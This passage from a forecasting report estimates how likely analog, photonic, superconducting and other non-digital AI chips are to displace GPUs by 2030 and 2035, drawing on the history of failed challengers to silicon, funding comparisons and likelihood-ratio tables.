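Zhu and colleagues explain why this is a serious problem for one of the main photonic designs, a mesh of interferometers. Before such a mesh can multiply by a matrix, a conventional processor has to work out the setting of every component. For a 12 × 12 matrix, this takes about 1.5 milliseconds, far longer than light takes to cross the chip. The delay hardly matters if the matrix stays the same for hours, but in attention the matrix changes with every token. Another family of designs represents numbers by the intensity of light, which can't be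 negative, so multiplying two signed numbers can take four separate multiplications.

Newer designs use fast modulators for both inputs. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, one was more energy-efficient than the B200, which shows that engineers can adapt photonics to attention. But a company that started designing an image-recognition chip in 2016 could have finished it only to find that customers wanted transformers, the attention-based models that researchers introduced in 2017.

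Language models also increasingly use floating-point numbers with few bits, which cover a wide range at low precision. Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, point out that a conventional analog array has to fit the whole range onto one scale, so its converters use most of the energy. They propose rescaling the signals before adding them. In their energy model, this handles four more bits of range without using more energy, but it requires a new circuit.

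Changes in AI models can also leave GPUs poorly matched to their work. Yu and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's Rubin generation offers 25 times as much arithmetic, relative to its memory speed, as attention over long documents needs. This mismatch creates an opening for new hardware, but they propose filling it with digital processors placed beneath the memory chips. In simulation, their design used 6.9 times less energy than an H100 for this attention step. Changing workloads can therefore favor a new kind of chip that is still digital CMOS, and a programmable digital chip can usually adapt with less redesign than an analog one.

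### Neural networks tolerate errors

Fowler's warning that errors spread through long chains of analog logic applies less to neural networks. Each output adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so small errors partly cancel, and developers can train a network to tolerate the rest. Language models lose little accuracy when they use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. IBM's analog speech-recognition chips were also nearly as accurate as digital hardware.

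Bornstein, Appenzeller and Raghuram (2025), investors in Unconventional AI, take the argument further in *Investing in Unconventional*. They argue that AI models are probabilistic, whereas GPUs have to represent probabilities as long lists of exact numbers. They suggest that analog chips could represent the distributions directly in their physics and in theory use about a thousandth of the power. However, random variation in a circuit is useful only if it follows the distribution that the model needs, so a model that can ignore small errors doesn't necessarily benefit from them.

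Tolerance of errors also has limits, and a chip can exceed them suddenly. Chen and colleagues measured LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The 8-bit digital version scored 5.5. In simulation, a mixture of 9-bit and 12-bit converters raised this to 7.0. Replacing the 9-bit converters with 8-bit ones raised it to 310, which makes the model useless. Increasing the number of inputs per column from 512 to 2,048 had a similar effect.

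Better engineering can recover much of the loss. Adding a 10-bit setting to the mixture brought perplexity down to 5.8 for the same converter energy. But the size of the loss depends on the model. With the original mixture, the average score on seven reasoning tests fell by about 7 percentage points for LLaMA-2-7B and by nearly 13 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model.

The strongest objection is that digital chips benefit from low precision too. A digital multiplier for 4-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, and it makes no random errors. The B200 can perform four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16. An analog chip needs models that tolerate both low precision and noise, so each reduction in precision may help digital chips more. Intel's analog neural chip relied on the same tolerance more than thirty years ago, and ordinary processors overtook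 it.

### Transistor scaling has slowed

Silicon's progress contributed to six of the twelve past failures, so the record would be a much poorer guide if that progress were ending. But engineers have announced silicon's limits many times, often while someone was promoting an alternative. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a history of the semiconductor industry, describes the predictions in the first three rows below.

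| Date | Source of the prediction | Expected limit | Challenger of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Wallmark and Marcus at RCA | Components two to five times smaller than many already in use | Tunnel diodes |
| 1969 | Keyes at IBM | About ten times the existing speed | Josephson logic |
| Mid-1980s | Texas Instruments | Features of about 100 nanometres | Quantum-effect devices |
| 1998 | The chemist Richard Smalley | Features of about 100 nanometres | Molecular electronics |
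| 2005 | The NSA's expert panel | CMOS had already reached its limits | RSFQ |

Several forecasters in the 1960s assumed that nobody could make features smaller than a micrometre (1,000 nanometres). Keyes wrote that going beyond his limit would require "radical deviations from the current lines of development". Texas Instruments had closed the laboratory that developed its quantum devices by the early 1990s, and silicon features shrank below 100 nanometres about a decade later. The table includes four of the twelve failures, so a claim that silicon is near its limit is poor evidence that a challenger will succeed.

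Some limits were real, though, and Shalf and Leland list two. Bipolar chips became too hot in the 1980s, so the industry switched to CMOS, which replaced bipolar but was also a form of silicon digital logic. Around 2004, engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, so the industry kept CMOS and put several processors on each chip.

Shalf and Leland expected useful two-dimensional shrinking of transistors to end by the mid-2020s, because their features would be only about a dozen atoms across. Khan compared the earlier alarms to Chicken Little's but argued that this time the danger was "clear and present". They were right that shrinking was becoming harder and more expensive. But a buyer of AI chips cares about the cost and energy of a calculation, and designers can improve both without smaller transistors. Shalf and Leland cited an Nvidia estimate that better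 circuit design could save a factor of two to three, and thought that running transistors at very low voltages might save a factor of ten.

AI chips have continued to improve since those warnings. The table compares measured energy per operation with Nvidia's published ratings, and shows what each rate of improvement would mean for a rival that takes five years to develop. The measured coefficients come from Karfakis and colleagues for the A100 and Vartziotis and colleagues for the H100. Both groups took them from the same series of GPU tests.

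| Measure of efficiency | Improvement | Time to double | Factor lost in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured energy per 16-bit operation, A100 (2020) to H100 (2022) | 1.35 times | 4.7 years | 2.1 |
| Rated 16-bit operations per watt, V100 (2017) to B200 (2024) | 5.4 times | 2.9 years | 3.3 |
| Assumed doubling every two years | – | 2 years | 5.7 |
| Rated operations per watt at each chip's lowest precision for neural networks, V100 (16-bit) to B200 (4-bit) | 22 times | 1.6 years | 9.0 |

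If GPU efficiency doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, in five years. A design that is ten times as efficient as today's GPUs would then be only 1.8 times as efficient as new ones, unless its team had improved it in the meantime. IBM's Josephson programme lost most of its expected lead in the same way.

Two years is a reasonable assumption for chips that can keep using lower precision, but too short for work that needs 16 bits. Lowering precision can't keep supplying the same gains, because 4-bit numbers leave little room for further cuts. The ratings also overstate real performance. Liu and colleagues report that large multiplications routinely push a B200 to its 1,000-watt limit, and the chip then lowers its clock speed.

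The measured rate is therefore the best evidence for this argument. If digital efficiency doubled only every five years, a challenger that took five years to develop would lose only half its lead. But the measurement covers one generation and one type of operation, so it can't show that progress has slowed permanently.

### Electricity limits growth

Available power may limit how much computing a data centre can do. Bornstein and colleagues write that new data centres of more than a gigawatt are now routine. *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025) contrasts data centres, which use 4% of US electricity, with the human brain, which runs on 20 watts. If buyers care mainly about computing per watt, they might accept the inconvenience of an unfamiliar chip.

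The brain is good evidence that physics allows very efficient intelligence, but not evidence of which device could provide it. How much buyers would pay for efficiency depends on whether electricity is merely expensive or unavailable.

Suppose a GPU and its cooling together draw 1.5 kilowatts, electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the chip runs continuously for four years. The electricity costs about $4,200. If the GPU itself costs $35,000, free electricity would reduce the combined cost by about 11%. A rival with poor software or an unproven factory could easily lose that advantage.

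Efficiency is worth far more when a data centre can't get any more power. A chip that does twice as much work per watt lets the owner sell twice as much computing from the same grid connection. Such shortages make buyers more willing to try new kinds of hardware, but they also increase the reward for improving GPUs and specialised digital chips. Owners can sometimes build generators or move to places with spare power instead.

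This argument has better historical support than the others. Transistors and CMOS, two of the six successful replacements, entered their first markets with lower power use as their main advantage. Low heat was also a major attraction of at least two of the twelve failures, Josephson logic and RSFQ. Low power was therefore about twice as common among the successes, although that comparison rests on four cases. These two successes also started in hearing aids and watches, where small batteries made low power use especially valuable.

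### Software is easier to move

Most AI developers write their models in a few frameworks, such as PyTorch. A new chip can run much of their work if its maker supports those frameworks, as EnCharge AI says it does. AI coding tools can also write and test the low-level routines that once required a large team at a chip company.

Adapting models to analog hardware is already partly automatic. Chen and colleagues' method identifies which parts of a model need the more precise converters. It took about 75 seconds to analyse LLaMA-2-7B on a GPU, and a company would need to run it only once per model.

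But software doesn't appear among the causes of any of the twelve failures. Most of those challengers offered a new switch for ordinary digital computers, so programmers might hardly have noticed the change. Frameworks reduce a software problem that analog chips create and that Josephson computers largely avoided. The parametron failed even though it had a ready-made program library.

AI-written code helps GPUs as well. Liu and colleagues made matrix multiplication on the B200 about 5% faster than Nvidia's best existing routines by redesigning how data move around the chip. General-purpose tuning programs given the same freedom produced results that were 17% to 21% slower than the standard software after 20 minutes. Better AI tools could find more such improvements for Nvidia's customers. They may help a newcomer more, since its software starts further behind. But Bornstein and colleagues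 still believe that only a very large performance gain could get a newcomer adopted alongside Nvidia's hardware and software.

### How far each argument should move the forecast

The ratios below are judgements for an analog or photonic chip aimed at AI inference. They should be lower for training, which usually needs greater precision. Where the low value is below 1, the condition may help digital chips more than the challenger.

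| Argument | Similar claims in the record | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One main operation | One failure, one success | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Tolerance of errors | One failure | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Slower transistor scaling | At least four failures | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Scarce electricity | At least two failures, two successes | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Easier software | At least one failure | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

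Slower scaling has the highest values because it could remove the most common cause of past failures. Its middle value is still modest because digital accelerators have kept improving. If measurements showed that several generations of GPUs had gained little efficiency at a fixed precision, that would justify raising the middle value towards 2.5.

Multiplying all five ratios would be a mistake because the arguments overlap. The focus on one operation and the tolerance of errors both explain why analog multiplication suits neural networks. Slower scaling and scarce electricity both matter mainly because they make energy per operation more important. Multiplying the five middle values gives 2.6, and multiplying the high ones gives 22.5, which is enough to make an unlikely success likely without any new evidence about the chip. The product of the larger value from each overlapping pair and the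 value for software is 1.8 in the middle case and 7.5 in the high case, and the high case still requires every optimistic judgement to be right.

A forecaster can also count slower scaling twice in another way. If they have already given past failures less weight because silicon's progress caused many of them, they have used part of this argument and should choose a ratio closer to 1.

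## Does AI-era money change the odds?

Today's challengers have far more money than earlier ones did, but this should raise a forecast of their success only slightly. The companies that make and buy digital chips are also spending much more, and most past failures had problems that a bigger budget probably would not have solved.

### Budgets then and now

The older amounts below are in 2026 dollars, adjusted for US consumer prices. The totals for Lightmatter, Celestial AI and EnCharge AI are widely reported figures from 2025 or earlier.

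| Programme or company | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's first parametron computer, 1957 | $0.5 million | One prototype |
| IBM's Josephson programme, 1964–1983 | $340 million | Whole programme |
| The NSA panel's RSFQ plan, 2005 | $630–740 million | Requested for five years |
| Lightmatter and Celestial AI | $1.4 billion | Total raised |
| Unconventional AI | $475 million | First round |
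| Mythic | $303 million | Total raised since 2012 |
| EnCharge AI | $144 million | Total raised |
| Neurophos | $110 million | Latest round |
| Normal Computing | $85 million | Total raised |
| Snowcap Compute and Great Sky | $37 million | First rounds |

The nine companies have raised about $2.5 billion, roughly seven times the cost of IBM's programme. More than half of that went to Lightmatter and Celestial AI, which have since moved mainly into optical links. The other seven have raised a little over three times what IBM spent.

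In 2016 Mody doubted that any company would again let a project like IBM's grow for 15 years into a team of 125 costing $50 million a year. Unconventional AI has since raised more in one round than IBM spent in 19 years. It expected at the time to need five years to develop a product, so it could spend about $95 million a year, compared with IBM's peak of about $70 million in today's money.

Superconducting logic has not attracted that kind of money. Great Sky, a Colorado company founded in 2024, combines superconducting circuits with optical communication. Great Sky and Snowcap have together raised only 5% to 6% of what the NSA's panel requested in 2005.

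### The challengers' share of spending

A challenger has to catch up with digital chips while they keep improving, so its budget matters mainly relative to what is spent on digital chips. Five companies with non-digital or superconducting designs (Unconventional AI, Mythic, Neurophos, Normal Computing and Great Sky) raised about $774 million between October 2025 and March 2026, a rate of roughly $1.5 billion a year.

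| Incumbent spending | Annual amount | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's research and development, at the rate of the quarter to July 2026 | $28 billion | 5% |
| TSMC's capital spending, 2026 guidance | $60–64 billion | 2.4% |
| Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies, at the same quarter's rate | $195 billion | 0.8% |

These rows shouldn't be added together, because Nvidia's sales pay for its research and for TSMC's wafers. The sales figure understates what cloud companies spend on data centres, since it leaves out buildings, power and other firms' chips.

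Nvidia spent $7.05 billion on research and development in that quarter, or about $77 million a day. Unconventional AI's $475 million would last six days at that rate. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia increased its research budget by $5.6 billion, more than twice what all nine companies have raised combined (Nvidia, 2026).

TSMC spent $15.7 billion on factories and equipment in the second quarter alone (TSMC, 2026). It had planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, but raised that to as much as $64 billion (van Gerven, 2026). Between 70% and 80% of the budget is for leading-edge processes.

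The $1.5 billion overstates the challengers' yearly spending in one way, because companies spend a funding round over several years and Unconventional AI's round was exceptionally large. But it leaves out research at universities, in government programmes and inside large companies. Nvidia's budget includes software and networking, and TSMC's factories also make phone chips.

Challengers may be no worse funded relative to the incumbent's budget than they were in the 1980s. IBM's Josephson programme and its two smaller American rivals together cost about $24 million a year at their peak, equivalent to about 1.2% of the roughly $2 billion a year IBM then spent on all its research and development. Challengers' spending today is equivalent to 5% of Nvidia's budget, which looks better, although IBM's budget also paid for work on disks, printers and software.

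An extra research dollar may also buy less progress in a mature technology than in a new one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A challenger with 5% of Nvidia's research budget could therefore make more than 5% of Nvidia's progress, if the challenger's device still has easy improvements left.

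Most investors who want an alternative to Nvidia are backing other digital chips. Semiconductor Engineering reported that in the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras raised $1 billion, MatX $500 million and Rebellions $400 million. Together with SambaNova, Axelera, Positron and Taalas, they raised $2.9 billion. The three non-digital or superconducting companies that raised money that quarter received a total of $174 million, about 6% as much. Hornstein and Weinberg, reporters at The Information, describe a similar rush in mid-2026, when Etched raised $800 million for a specialised AI chip.

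### How money could help

The most direct benefit of AI-era money is more attempts. This raises the chance that at least one challenger succeeds, without making any particular one more likely to succeed. A forecaster should therefore add the new attempts to the count but leave the likelihood ratio unchanged. A boom may lower the average quality of the attempts if investors start backing ideas they would once have rejected.

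Money also gives start-ups more time. Mythic would probably count as an abandonment if investors hadn't rescued it in 2023. Digital start-ups need that time too. Semiconductor Engineering reported that Tachyum, founded in 2016, raised $220 million in late 2025, partly to send its processor for manufacture.

The causes of the twelve past failures suggest where more money could have helped. A larger budget might have solved manufacturing problems, developed a missing memory or kept a company going until customers appeared. It is less likely to have fixed a weak switch or slowed silicon's progress. Eight of the twelve attempts had at least one of those last two problems, and the cause of a ninth failure is unknown. The other three, molecular electronics, carbon nanotubes and memristors, were all hard to make. More money might have changed the outcome for them, but it might also have only delayed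 their failure.

**Access to factories** is harder to buy than it was. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC's factories were running at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia increased its commitments to buy supplies and capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. A start-up can't outbid Nvidia for leading-edge production. Analog and photonic companies can avoid some of the competition because many of their designs use older processes, but any digital companion chip may still need a newer process.

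Willing buyers could matter more than investors. If the largest cloud companies moved 1% of what they spend with Nvidia to new kinds of hardware, the challengers would receive almost $2 billion a year, more than they now raise from investors. Sales would also give them products to improve with each generation. Nvidia tells its shareholders that demand from gamers paid for the GPU designs it later adapted to AI.

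But Nvidia is using its own money to secure future customers. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments connected with a data-centre campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The campus will contain only Nvidia's computing hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia also held $99 billion of equity investments in July, about 40 times what the nine challengers have raised.

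### How it could fail to help

**Incumbents can buy promising teams.** Nvidia paid about $13 billion in connection with Groq, a maker of digital inference chips, in the year to January 2026, and another $2.9 billion in the following six months. It describes the arrangement as a non-exclusive licence. The payments total six times what the nine challengers have raised combined.

A challenge can continue after the company behind it is sold. If Nvidia bought an analog company and the analog chips came to perform a tenth of the world's AI inference, that would count as partial displacement, because the grade depends on the technology, not its owner. The known cases are less encouraging. Intel bought Naveen Rao's first chip company, Nervana, for more than $400 million, according to Nellis, and dropped Nervana's chips in 2020. Marvell wanted Celestial AI for its optical links.

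Engineers can also move to the incumbent technology without a company being sold. Mody writes that Carl Anderson, a veteran of the Josephson programme, later helped IBM replace bipolar chips with CMOS. IBM therefore got a return on its investment in superconducting logic, but through its work on silicon chips.

**Investors can profit without displacement**, so a large funding round doesn't mean they expect it. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia bought back its own shares at an average of about $209, a price that values the company at around $5 trillion. Suppose a successful challenger would be worth a tenth of that, or $500 billion. Unconventional AI's valuation of $4.5 billion then requires only this chance of success:

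4.5 / 500 = 0.9%

If investors want a return of 20% a year for ten years, the chance of success has to be about six times higher, or 5.6%. Issuing more shares later would raise that figure, and the possibility of selling the company early would lower it. Investors could therefore rationally back Unconventional AI even if they think its chance of success is no higher than the base rate for past challengers.

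The need for revenue can also push companies to **develop products before the physics is ready**. Several photonic companies turned to optical links, and Normal Computing is spending most of its latest funding round on design software. Unconventional AI was preparing for production less than a year after its launch, though it hadn't published an energy measurement. IBM's researchers had the opposite problem, since they could postpone basic choices for years.

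**A funding boom can end.** Chip start-ups tracked by Semiconductor Engineering raised $1.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, $6 billion in the third, $3 billion in the fourth and $8.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If there were a 10% chance each year that funding dried up, a company that needed funding for five years would have a 59% chance of avoiding an interruption (0.9⁵).

Backers also tend to leave together. Sperry cancelled its Josephson project at the same time as IBM. In a study for the US Navy the following year, the National Research Council urged the government to take over the work, but Mody reports that the government never did.

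### Has funding predicted success?

None of the twelve earlier attempts displaced silicon, so their record can't show whether AI-era money changes the odds. IBM abandoned both of its large superconducting programmes. The parametron, which came closest to success, began with a cheap prototype. But large programmes also leave better records, so these three cases are weak evidence about the effect of funding.

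The recent cohort of fifteen companies gives a slightly better test. By widely reported totals, seven of them have raised at least $100 million:

- four of the nine that are still developing their original kind of computer (44%)
- three of the six that have abandoned it or moved into optical links (50%)

Funding made no visible difference, though with so few companies it could easily have had a moderate effect that doesn't show.

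These numbers also limit how much a forecaster can infer from a large funding round. If nearly all fifteen companies eventually fail, about 47% of the failures will have raised at least $100 million. Even if every successful company raises that much, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.1 (1/0.47).

Of the ten companies in the cohort that date from 2021 or earlier, eight still appear to operate independently, although a company can outlive its original idea. Rain AI was looking for a buyer in 2025, and Celestial AI agreed to be bought. By comparison, about a third of all new American businesses last ten years. The cohort's survival rate is probably too high because the cohort omits small companies that closed quietly.

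But only four of the ten are still open as challengers. The ten are about eight years old on average, so roughly 10% a year have given up or changed direction. If that rate continues, about six of the nine companies now open will still be trying at the end of 2030, and three or four at the end of 2035.

### AI-aided engineering

Cheaper and faster engineering could help challengers even if their funding doesn't. In the best-known claim of this kind, Rao says AI tools put Unconventional AI's test chips well ahead of its original plan. He told Nellis that "things have gone a lot faster than anticipated."

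Rao was explaining why he had bought a company with production experience, so he had a reason to emphasise the progress. The report doesn't describe the tools or the test results. A test chip is an early step. Later steps, such as making thousands of identical chips and persuading customers to rely on them, depend less on design work. His account is reasonable evidence that design went faster than planned, but weak evidence that a competitive product will arrive early.

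Even with better tools, designers have to wait for a factory to make each test chip. Suppose one round of design, manufacture and testing takes a year, including four months in the factory. If AI halves the other eight months, the round takes eight months instead of twelve, so development is only 1.5 times as fast.

Digital designers can use the same tools. In the earlier example, a challenger's tenfold lead shrank to 1.8 times over five years of development because GPU efficiency doubled every two years. With AI tools, the remaining lead depends on which side speeds up more:

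| Challenger's development | GPU progress | Challenger's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | Current pace | 1.8 times |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 1.8 times |
| 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 2.7 times |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast | None |

If digital CMOS and its challengers speed up equally, CMOS keeps the same lead, but any displacement would come sooner, which matters for a forecast with a deadline. At 1.5 times the old pace, the nine years to the end of 2035 would contain as much work as 13.5 years did before. In the Jeffreys estimate that counts years since 1960, this raises the chance of displacement by then from 6% to 9%.

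Digital chips may currently have the advantage. Engineers describe digital logic in code, which AI writes well and software can check automatically. ChipAgents, which has raised $74 million, says its AI agents make engineers ten times as productive at this work. Ricursive Intelligence has raised $335 million to automate chip design, from investors including Nvidia's venture fund. Maieutic Semiconductors, which makes an AI assistant for analog design, had raised $6 million by the end of 2025.

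AI tools would favour a challenger more if its main obstacle were design and simulations accurately predicted how the finished chip would behave. EnCharge AI's capacitors, whose values depend on their shape, should suit such tools better than memory cells that vary unpredictably. A new technology may also have more good designs left to find than a mature one. Normal Computing has used its own AI-based software to design a thermodynamic chip and send it for manufacture, so small teams can already apply these tools to unusual hardware.

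Faster AI research also has a drawback for specialised chips. If model designs change twice as quickly, a chip that takes five years to develop has to handle ten years' worth of changes at the old pace.

### A range for the likelihood ratio

The ratios below are judgements for an analog or photonic challenger in AI inference by the end of 2035.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and access to factories | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
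| AI-aided engineering | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Both together | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The low values are below 1 because digital chipmakers have more money and, for now, better-suited AI tools. The two factors overlap because well-funded companies can afford the most AI assistance, so the combined range is narrower than the product of the two rows.

The combined ratio should be closer to 1 for the end of 2030, because setting up factories and waiting for customers to test the hardware would take up much of the time until then. It should be about 1 for superconducting logic, which has attracted little of the money. The table leaves out buyers' willingness to try new hardware to save power, because the earlier ratio for scarce electricity already includes it.

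## Combining the evidence into a dated forecast

There is roughly an 8% chance that a challenger will supply at least a tenth of new AI inference capacity by the end of 2035, and a 1% chance by the end of 2030. The chance that one will supply most of it by 2035 is about 2%. These figures are a worked illustration that combines the historical record with judgements about today's chips. Other reasonable judgements would change the 8% estimate to anything from below 1% to almost 30%.

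### From probability to odds

Likelihood ratios multiply odds, so the forecaster has to convert the starting probability first. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Take the 3.1% base rate that fifteen failures gave, and suppose the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3:

- starting odds: 0.031 / 0.969 = 0.032
- new odds: 0.032 × 3 = 0.096
- new probability: 0.096 / 1.096 = 8.8%, or about 9%

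With a ratio of 10, the odds become 0.32, which is a probability of about 24%. Multiplying the probability by 10 instead would wrongly give 31%, and would turn a 20% chance into 200%.

### A worked example for analog chips

Analog chips for AI inference have the best prospects of the current families, so they make a useful example.

**The starting chance** that an analog challenger will ever supply a tenth of new capacity is 10%. The record of twelve attempts gives 3.8% if the parametron's share of the Japanese market doesn't count as a success and 11.5% if it does. The midpoint is about 8%. Giving a 15% weight to changes within silicon, at their more cautious success rate of 25%, raises this to 10%.

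**The likelihood ratio** combines the earlier middle values of 1.8 for AI workloads and 1.3 for money and AI-aided engineering, whose product is 2.3. But AI coding tools contribute to both easier software and faster chip design, so multiplying the values partly counts the same effect twice, and 2 is safer. That raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.22 and the probability from 10% to 18%.

**The timing share** is the fraction of that 18% that falls before the deadline. For a deadline at the end of 2035, the share is 30%, so the dated forecast is 0.18 × 0.30, or about 5%.

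A forecaster should use each fact in only one of these steps. The starting chance is already higher because ordinary factories can make analog chips. Counting this again as evidence with a ratio of 2 would raise the eventual chance from 18% to 31% without any new information. Similarly, the timing step accounts for the fact that no analog company has reported shipping to large data centres, so that fact doesn't also lower the ratio.

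When two pieces of evidence are related, the forecaster should ask how surprising the second would be to someone who already knew the first. A large funding round and a big engineering team might each justify a ratio of 1.5 alone. But a company that has just raised $475 million will almost certainly hire engineers, so together they justify little more than 1.5.

### From a working chip to a tenth of the market

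The timing share has to allow for redesigns, factory time and sales growth. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran late. Making the wafers takes about 12 weeks, or 14 to 20 for advanced processes, so a team that needs three versions waits most of a year for the factory.

Large-scale production takes longer still. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) says that moving from prototype to mass production often takes ten years or more. Even if Unconventional AI beat its original five-year plan and had a product in 2028, it would have only two years to win a tenth of the market before the first deadline.

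The market is also growing quickly. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) reports that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Suppose a challenger starts with a thousandth of new capacity and wants a tenth five years later. Its share must grow a hundredfold, or 2.5 times a year, so its output must grow by:

2.5 × 3.3 ≈ 8.3 times a year

Even if the whole market only doubled each year, the challenger would still have to grow fivefold. Neurophos doesn't expect to ship its optical chip before 2028, and then only in the thousands, according to TechSpot. The company imagines racks of 256 chips, so 9,000 chips would fill about 35 racks.

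However, new designs can reach this scale. Google began using its TPUs in 2015, and by the end of 2025 they had made Google the largest holder of AI compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. But TPUs are digital, and Google was a guaranteed customer for its own chips.

The 30% share for 2035 assumes that an eventual success is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 30 years, nine of which fall before the end of 2035. The same assumption gives 13% for the end of 2030, but four years is too little time for production to grow, so the example uses 5%.

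These shares are very uncertain. *Timing Technology* argues that technologists often predict correctly what will happen but miss the date by years. People described virtual reality in the 1950s, and smartphones disappointed their backers for years before they suddenly became popular. Most of the essay's examples eventually succeeded, so they support a wide range of dates but not a higher chance that alternative hardware will eventually succeed.

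### The forecast for each family

The next table applies the same steps to the other families.

| Family | Starting chance of a tenth | Likelihood ratio | Eventual chance | Share by end of 2030 | Share by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog | 10% | 2 | 18% | 5% | 30% |
| Photonic | 9% | 1.5 | 13% | 2% | 20% |
| Superconducting | 8% | 1.4 | 11% | 1% | 5% |
| Thermodynamic | 9% | 1 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
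| Neuromorphic, analog designs only | 9% | 1 | 9% | 1% | 5% |

Photonic chips get a lower ratio than analog ones because most of the companies that set out to compute with light have switched to optical links. Superconducting chips benefit from slower CMOS scaling and scarce electricity, but have attracted little money and need a new production line. Thermodynamic chips get a ratio of 1 because today's large models don't need what these chips do best. The table leaves out digital neuromorphic chips because they aren't challengers to digital CMOS.

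The displacement forecast uses the same method, with a starting chance of 7% for analog chips. Its timing share for 2035 is 10%, because winning a majority takes longer than winning a tenth. Each cell in the forecast table gives the chance by the end of 2030, then by the end of 2035. "At least a tenth" includes the chance of a majority, so subtracting the last column from it gives the chance of partial displacement only.

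| Family (AI inference, middle case) | Niche survival | Absorption | At least a tenth | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog | 5%, 30% | 15%, 30% | 1%, 5% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Photonic | 5%, 5% | 80%, 85% | 0.3%, 3% | under 0.1%, 0.4% |
| Superconducting | 2%, 10% | 1%, 3% | 0.1%, 0.5% | under 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Thermodynamic | under 1%, 10% | 2%, 10% | 0.1%, 1% | under 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Neuromorphic, analog | 30%, 50% | 5%, 10% | 0.1%, 0.5% | under 0.1%, 0.1% |
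| At least one family | 35%, 70% | 80%, 90% | 1%, 8% | 0.2%, 2% |

The chance that at least one family reaches a tenth of the market by 2035 would be 10% if the families' outcomes were independent and 5% if they all succeeded or failed together. The 8% in the last row is about halfway between these figures.

The niche and absorption figures are looser judgements. Four of the twelve attempts in the record ended in a niche and one in absorption. A niche requires five years of sales, so a product launched after 2025 can't qualify by the end of 2030. Innatera's Pulsar, a partly analog neuromorphic chip for small devices, could barely qualify, because Jon Peddie Research's *Neuromorphic the other AI processor* dates its introduction to 2025.

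Photonics is already close to absorption. Yole Group's *AI redefines the optical transceiver market* (2026) forecasts that sales of optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back, will grow from $23.4 billion in 2025 to $112.3 billion in 2031. Under a stricter definition that required the optical part to compute, the 80% forecast for 2030 would fall to perhaps 10%.

### Low, middle and high cases

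For analog chips by the end of 2035, the three cases are:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of a tenth | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Eventual chance | 3% | 18% | 39% |
| Share by end of 2035 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance by end of 2035 | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |

The high ratio is 4, not the 19 produced by multiplying the highest earlier values, because 19 would require every optimistic judgement to be right. To extend the forecast from analog chips to the whole field, the next table multiplies the low and high results for a tenth and for displacement by 1.4, which is roughly the ratio between the two forecasts in the middle case. Each cell again gives the figure for 2030, then the figure for 2035.

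| Outcome for at least one family | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche survival | 10%, 40% | 35%, 70% | 50%, 85% |
| Absorption | 15%, 40% | 80%, 90% | 90%, 95% |
| At least a tenth of inference | under 0.1%, 0.7% | 1%, 8% | 8%, 28% |
| Displacement in inference | under 0.1%, under 0.1% | 0.2%, 2% | 2%, 10% |
| At least a tenth of training | under 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.3%, 2.5% | 3%, 12% |

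Training gets lower ratios and a smaller timing share because it usually needs more precision. Displacement in training by 2035 is below 1% in the middle case.

The likelihood ratio affects the 2035 forecast most. With the other inputs at their middle values, raising the ratio from 0.8 to 4 raises the analog forecast from 2% to 9%. Varying the timing moves it from 3% to 9%, and varying the base rate moves it from 2% to 7%. For 2030, timing matters most. A forecaster who has settled on a base rate would therefore gain most from finding out when products will ship and whether they beat GPUs.

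Counting years since 1960 gave higher chances of displacement, 3% by 2030 and 6% by 2035 with the Jeffreys prior. The 2030 figure is much too high because the method uses only how long silicon has lasted and can't account for the fact that every challenger still has to start selling in volume.

### What should change the forecast

The ratios below are also judgements. The last column applies each one separately to the 5% chance that analog chips will supply a tenth of new inference capacity by the end of 2035.

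| Observation | Threshold | Direction and ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmark of a full system | At least twice the tokens per joule of the newest GPU server, with equal accuracy, on a model less than a year old | Up, 4 | 17% |
| Repeat orders | A second order, worth at least $1 billion, from one of the largest cloud companies | Up, 6 | 24% |
| Frontier model trained on the hardware | The hardware performs most of the training operations | Up, 15 | 44% |
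| Faster improvement | Three generations gain on GPUs in the same workload | Up, 3 | 14% |
| Cancelled production run | A leading company cancels, or delays by over a year, for technical reasons | Down, 0.4 | 2% |
| No product | No analog chips in commercial data-centre use by the end of 2029 | Down, 0.2 | 1% |

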